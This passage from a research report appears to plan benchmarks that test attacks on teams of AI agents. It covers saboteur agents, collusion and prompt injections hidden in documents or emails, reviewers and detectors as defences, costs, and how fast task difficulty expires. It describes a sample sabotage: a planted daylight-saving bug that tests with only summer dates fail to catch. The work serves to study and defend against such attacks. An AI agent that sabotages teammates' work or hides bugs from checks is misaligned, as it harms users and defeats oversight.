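The cost changes fairly little between success rates of 30% and 80% and rises quickly above that. The assumption about q is crude, but it may well roughly describe teams that share all their files and tools. On a strongly team-dependent task, a high success rate would do no harm. The upper limit also leaves some room for the next generation of models, which will probably score higher on the same tasks.

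The lower limit is easier to dispute. At a 20% success rate, the same calculation gives about 215 runs, which is feasible. But few developers would deploy a team that fails four times out of five, so the result would be weak evidence about teams in use. Wang points out that when a model almost never solves a problem, nearly every run fails and provides no information. Long tasks could still be useful at lower success rates if the benchmark gave credit for partial progress.

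The range should apply to individual tasks as well as to the average. Suppose the honest team always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. Its average is an ideal 50%, but half of the benchmark is too easy and the other half is too hard, so if q is 95% on the tasks the team solves, the saboteur causes a drop of only 1.5 points.

Tests on routine work that a team completes 98% of the time fall outside this range, so experimenters will need more runs and should check whether the other agents are repairing any sabotage. Those testing for theft can ignore the range as long as the agents reliably reach the data that the attacker wants.

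## Building a benchmark hard enough for current models

To test attacks on current teams of agents, researchers need tasks that the strongest models of late 2026 often fail, that require more than one agent, and that come with attacks. Existing task sets usually have one or two of these properties, and none of the six discussed here has all three.

### Existing task sets

Terminal-Bench has the best record of staying difficult. Agents work at a command line on jobs such as training a model or tracing a fault in a data pipeline, and automatic tests check the result. Version 3.0 came out in July 2026 with 74 tasks. The Terminal-Bench team reported that the best models passed about 34% of them, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 3.0* later listed Claude Opus 5 at 42.7%. Version 4.0 replaced it within weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first on the new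 version at 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%, so the strongest models still fail about a third of the tasks.

But these are tasks for one agent, and using a team seems to raise scores only a little. On the older version 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% alone and 91.9% with subagents, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026).

Results on Hard-51, a set of 51 difficult jobs from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, show how easily a weak baseline can make a team look necessary. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on these jobs in three single-agent harnesses and several kinds of team. The best existing team design solved 22 jobs, more than the simplest single-agent harness, which solved 14, but fewer than another single-agent harness, which solved 33.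 The paper's own team design solved 34. Hard-51 may also be getting easier for current models, since OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a need for teams. Its 100 tasks take place in an online role-playing game, where 3 to 20 agents have different skills, equipment and starting points. In one task, miners dig up ore, a smelter turns it into iron bars and smiths forge the weapons. Teams running on Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0% of the tasks. A single agent with all the roles and items completed 28.6%, and a team that couldn't exchange messages completed 22.9%.

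The comparison is not quite fair, because each agent takes one action per round, so even the smallest team could act three times as often as the single agent. The 28.6% probably comes from a 35-task subset used elsewhere in the paper, since it matches 10 tasks out of 35 but no whole number of tasks out of 100. The normal team scored 54.3% on that subset, so the gap would still be large. The bigger problem is that the four main models were all from cheap tiers or out of date, and nobody knows how a late-2026 frontier model would do.

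The Minecraft tasks in *Collaborating Action by Action*, called MineCollab, have the same problem. They divide materials and tools so that no agent can finish a building alone, but the best model in the 2025 results was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 0.47 on crafting, 0.64 on cooking and 0.36 on construction. The construction score measures how closely the building matches a blueprint.

The two sets that include attacks don't need teams. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit-Bench, which has 210 tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare. Teams have 4.6 roles on average, each with its own permissions, but every task also comes in a single-agent version. For 105 of the tasks, the benchmark adds two prompt injections, two ambiguous goals and one technical fault, but no compromised team member.

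*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tests one agent in a shared office workspace with 115 to 328 files. The agent does banking, legal or consulting work, and 180 attacks hide instructions in documents, emails or scripts. The attacks succeeded 8% of the time on Opus 5 and 33% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also had the best score on the ordinary work. The tasks come from a benchmark on which the best model succeeds 68.6% of the time, but nine of the 15 chosen for APEX-Harm are easy, which suits a test of theft better than a test of sabotage.

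| Task set | Best score | Hard for the strongest models of late 2026? | Needs a team? | Includes attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorld | 52.0%, Gemini 3 Flash | Unknown | Probably, though the single agent had fewer actions | No |
| MineCollab | 0.36–0.64, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unknown | Yes, as long as materials and tools stay divided | No |
| HarnessAudit-Bench | Gives credit for checkpoints, not only finished tasks | Unclear | No | Yes, prompt injections |
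| APEX-Harm | 68.6% on the benchmark that supplied its tasks | Partly | No | Yes, injections and malicious scripts |
| Terminal-Bench | 42.7% on 3.0 (Opus 5), 67.2% on 4.0 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Yes | Little sign of it | No |
| Hard-51 | 66.7%, team on Sonnet 4.6 | Unknown, probably less than before | No | No |

ORBIT's shared-repository experiment comes closer than any of these, but its agents worked on separate issues. Linking the issues would make the agents depend on each other.

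### Building one task

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) is a useful template for hard tasks. Each task is a chain of large coding requests that build on the code from earlier ones. Every step has its own instructions, tests and reference solution, and a time budget of several hours. The benchmark gives the whole chain to one agent, but a benchmark builder could divide a similar chain among several agents.

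Suppose the task is to improve a program that clinics use to book appointments. (The task and its results are invented.) It needs four changes: storing times with their time zones, allowing repeating appointments, sending reminders, and converting old records to the new format. Each of four agents makes one change in a shared repository, and the final tests run all the changes together. Before accepting the task, the builder checks that:

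1. A reference solution passes the tests, and doing nothing fails them.
2. The team's failures come from real difficulty.
3. One agent with an equal budget does clearly worse.
4. Removing any one agent lowers success.
5. The honest team succeeds between 30% and 80% of the time.

**Reference solution.** The builder writes all four changes and confirms that they pass the tests and that the original code fails them. Terminal-Bench 3.0 requires both checks, and its reviewers also run agents that try to pass by cheating. A sabotage benchmark needs one more check, where the builder plants a bug in the reference solution to see whether the tests catch it. Here, the bug moves repeating appointments by an hour when the clocks change. The tests still pass because all their dates are in summer, so the builder adds a winter date. Without it, the benchmark would have counted a successful sabotage as a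 success for the team.

A low success rate can come from a faulty test rather than a hard task. For example, an honest team solves a task in 6 of 20 attempts. The builder reads the 14 failures and finds that five contain working code, which failed because a test required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. After the builder corrects the test and regrades the saved work, the team has 11 successes.

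Such faults are common. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points. Choosing tasks because models fail them makes the problem worse, since a broken task can look extremely hard. OpenAI audited problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. According to *Frontier-Bench* (Bharadwaj, Romero Calvo and colleagues, 2026), reviewers for Terminal-Bench 3.0 keep a task only if agents fail because of "a genuine capability gap".

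The builder runs the merger test by giving a single agent the same deadline as the team. The agent solves the task in 1 of 20 attempts with a simple harness and in 4 of 20 with a harness that clears its context between changes. The builder compares the better result, 4, with the team's 11.

If the single agent had solved the task 10 times, the builder would have had to link more changes together or shorten the deadline. A short deadline favours a team, much as AgentWorld's limit on rounds does, because a team's agents can work at the same time. But the task is realistic only if users would face such a deadline.

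To check whether each agent is needed, the builder removes them one at a time and gives the removed agent's work and budget to the others. If nobody took over the work, success would fall whether or not the task needed a separate agent. The team succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts without the time-zone agent, 5 without the repeating-appointments agent and 4 without the records agent, but it still succeeds in 10 without the reminders agent.

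The others can easily replace the reminders agent, so they could probably repair its sabotage too. The builder therefore gives the reminders work to the agent that handles repeating appointments. The new team of three, with the same total budget, succeeds 12 times in 20, and at most 5 times in 20 when any one agent is missing. The single agent's result still applies, because its task and budget have not changed.

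AgentWorld gives a first estimate of which agents matter, using less compute than removing each agent in turn. A language model traces which actions led to the team's success, and this gives the share of each agent's actions that helped. When Shu and colleagues checked 84 of these judgements, a human agreed with 82% of them. But an agent can help without being hard to replace, so finding out whether the team needs an agent still requires removing it.

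**Usable range.** The final team succeeds 60% of the time, which is inside the range, but with only 20 attempts the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points. The builder also selected tasks on which the team did well and the single agent did badly, and some of those results were luck. The published comparison should therefore use fresh runs, pooled over all the accepted tasks.

### What it costs

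Running Opus 5 on all of Terminal-Bench 3.0 costs about $5,800, according to Snorkel AI. A full run has about 370 attempts, five per task, so each attempt costs roughly $16. The table applies the full-run price to a test of four attacks and five defence settings, including no defence.

| Experiment | Full runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack against every defence setting | 20 | $116,000 |
| Honest team with each defence setting | 5 | $29,000 |
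| One agent with an equal budget | 1 | $5,800 |
| Total | 26 | $150,800 |

These prices are for single agents. A team limited to the same token budget would cost about the same, but Kim and colleagues estimated that teams need 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to match a single agent's performance. With that many tokens, the 25 team runs would cost between $232,000 and $899,000.

The choice of model can greatly reduce the cost of testing. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on the benchmark for about $4,700, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58.2% for about $600. At the lower price, all 26 runs would cost about $15,600. A group with little money could therefore test a strong model, though it would learn less about the others.

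Easy tasks are even cheaper to run. A full run of Terminal-Bench 2.1 cost between $200 and $600 for most leaderboard entries, and running all 180 APEX-Harm cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $103.

Building the tasks may cost more than running the attacks. Checking the booking task took 220 attempts: 20 by the first team, 40 by single agents, 80 with one of the first team's four agents removed, 20 by the new team and 60 with one of its three agents removed. At $16 each, those attempts cost about $3,500. Checking sixty such tasks would cost around $210,000, so a builder should first run a few attempts at each task and drop the tasks that clearly fail.

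People's time is an additional cost. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the company spent about 40 hours on each task in its coding benchmark. At that rate, 60 tasks would take 2,400 hours, or $240,000 if an hour of expert work costs $100.

### Screening on small models

A cheaper design is to test every combination of attack and defence on a small model, then repeat some of them on a frontier model. Running GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI's cheapest tier, on all of Terminal-Bench 4.0 cost about $100, so screening all 20 combinations and the five honest-team runs would cost roughly $2,500.

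But Luna solved only 16.4% of those tasks, so it needs easier versions, such as a booking task with two linked changes instead of four. The builder can adjust these versions until Luna's honest team also scores in the usable range.

For the second stage, the researchers might choose the four combinations that did the most damage and four of the remaining 16 at random. With the five honest-team runs, that makes 13 full runs on the frontier model. The whole design then costs about $78,000, compared with $145,000 for running everything on the frontier model.

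The random choices are there to catch attacks that looked harmless on the small model, but they can easily miss some. If two of the 16 remaining combinations are dangerous on the frontier model, the chance that neither is among the four chosen is

C(14, 4) / C(16, 4) = 1,001 / 1,820 = 55%.

Screening is most likely to miss attacks that take skill, such as sabotage and collusion, so researchers should send these to the second stage regardless of what the small model does. Agents that ask each other for help only when stuck on hard tasks may not do so on the easier versions.

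The screen can also reject a good defence. A reviewer running on a small model may miss bugs that a frontier model would catch, so at least one setting with a reviewer should go to the second stage too. The researchers should decide in advance what result would make them abandon the shortcut. For example, if any of the four randomly chosen combinations causes a large attack drop, they could run all 20 combinations on the frontier model.

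### How quickly difficulty expires

A benchmark can become too easy within months. ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like reasoning puzzles, is an extreme case. Frontier models scored under 1% when it launched, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The 30-point gap means that a task's difficulty can also depend heavily on the harness.

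The Terminal-Bench tasks stayed hard for somewhat longer. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced version 2.0, reported that frontier models scored below 65%. By October 2026, Opus 5.5 had reached 87.64% on the corrected version, 2.1, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Some of that rise came from repairing the tasks.

SWE-Bench Pro gives a rough idea of how long tasks stay in the usable range. Its scores rose by 57 points in eight months, or about seven points a month. At that rate, a benchmark would go from 30% to 80% in about seven months, and researchers might spend much of that time running experiments and writing the paper.

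The evaluator METR measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a task of length L reaches even odds for a model with a current horizon of H after

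3.6 × log₂(L / H) months.

Models would therefore take about seven months to reach even odds of completing a task four times as long as the current horizon. The longest horizon METR reports for public models is 27 hours, so that task would take a skilled person 108 hours. If models are to need two years to reach even odds, the task must require about 2,700 hours of skilled work, which is more than a year for one person. Benchmark builders can't realistically stay ahead of models for long just by making tasks longer.

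A task remains useful for a while after models reach a 50% success rate on it, because that rate is the middle of the usable range. METR's figures are also for models, not for teams with a saboteur. But a task can stop needing several agents before it stops being difficult. If a new model can keep track of the whole booking program, one agent may do as well as a team of three, even though both still fail often. The builder should therefore repeat the single-agent comparison for every new generation of models.

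### Keeping a benchmark useful

The easiest remedy is to date every result and name the model, harness and benchmark version. Readers can then see which systems the result applies to, though an old test remains no harder. For example, Opus 5 scored 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 53.9% on 4.0, but the two runs used different harnesses and effort settings, and the new version had longer time limits, corrected tasks and eight fewer tasks. A reader who compared scores across versions could easily mistake such changes for progress.

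The Terminal-Bench team now numbers its versions by how much of the evaluation must be redone. A change in the first number means running the agents again, a change in the second means regrading their saved work, and a change in the third means the old results are still valid. A security benchmark could do the same and also save the agents' messages. Researchers could then test a new detector on old runs for very little money, though they would need new runs to see how the agents respond when the detector blocks something.

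A benchmark stays useful for longer if its difficulty can be adjusted. MineCollab can generate buildings with more rooms or materials, and recipes with more steps. Shu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write a harder variant of each AgentWorld task, with bigger goals, more distant starting points or fewer supplies. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 52% on the original tasks to 24% on the variants. A person checked ten of the variants and judged that all ten still required collaboration.

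A builder can also make a task harder in ways that don't help test teamwork. AgentWorld's success rate fell from 54.3% to 29.4% on the 35-task subset when agents lost the documents explaining the game, but removing documents mostly tests whether agents can find information. For the booking program, adding a shared waiting list for several clinics would be better than hiding the manual, because the agents would have more decisions to coordinate. Researchers should set the difficulty using honest runs only, before they see how well any attack works. Otherwise, they could choose the level that makes their attack or defence look best.

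Keeping tasks private helps because models may have seen the answers to public ones. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public. But private tasks still get easier as models improve, and outsiders can't check them for faults. The attacks also need some protection, since a developer who has seen them can tune a defence to catch those specific attacks.

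Renewing the tasks addresses both problems but takes a lot of work. If 60 tasks each last seven months and take 40 hours to replace, replacing them would occupy two people full time. Even Terminal-Bench, which has more than 100 contributors and reviewers, added no new tasks in version 4.0. It removes a task as saturated only when every class of model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. That rule works for ranking models, but a sabotage test should also drop any task that the strongest team always solves, unless the team needs every member to solve it.

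The best choice for most groups is probably a set of adjustable public tasks with dated results, plus a small private set of tasks and attacks. If a defence works much better on the public attacks than on private ones of the same kind, its developer has probably fitted it to the public ones.
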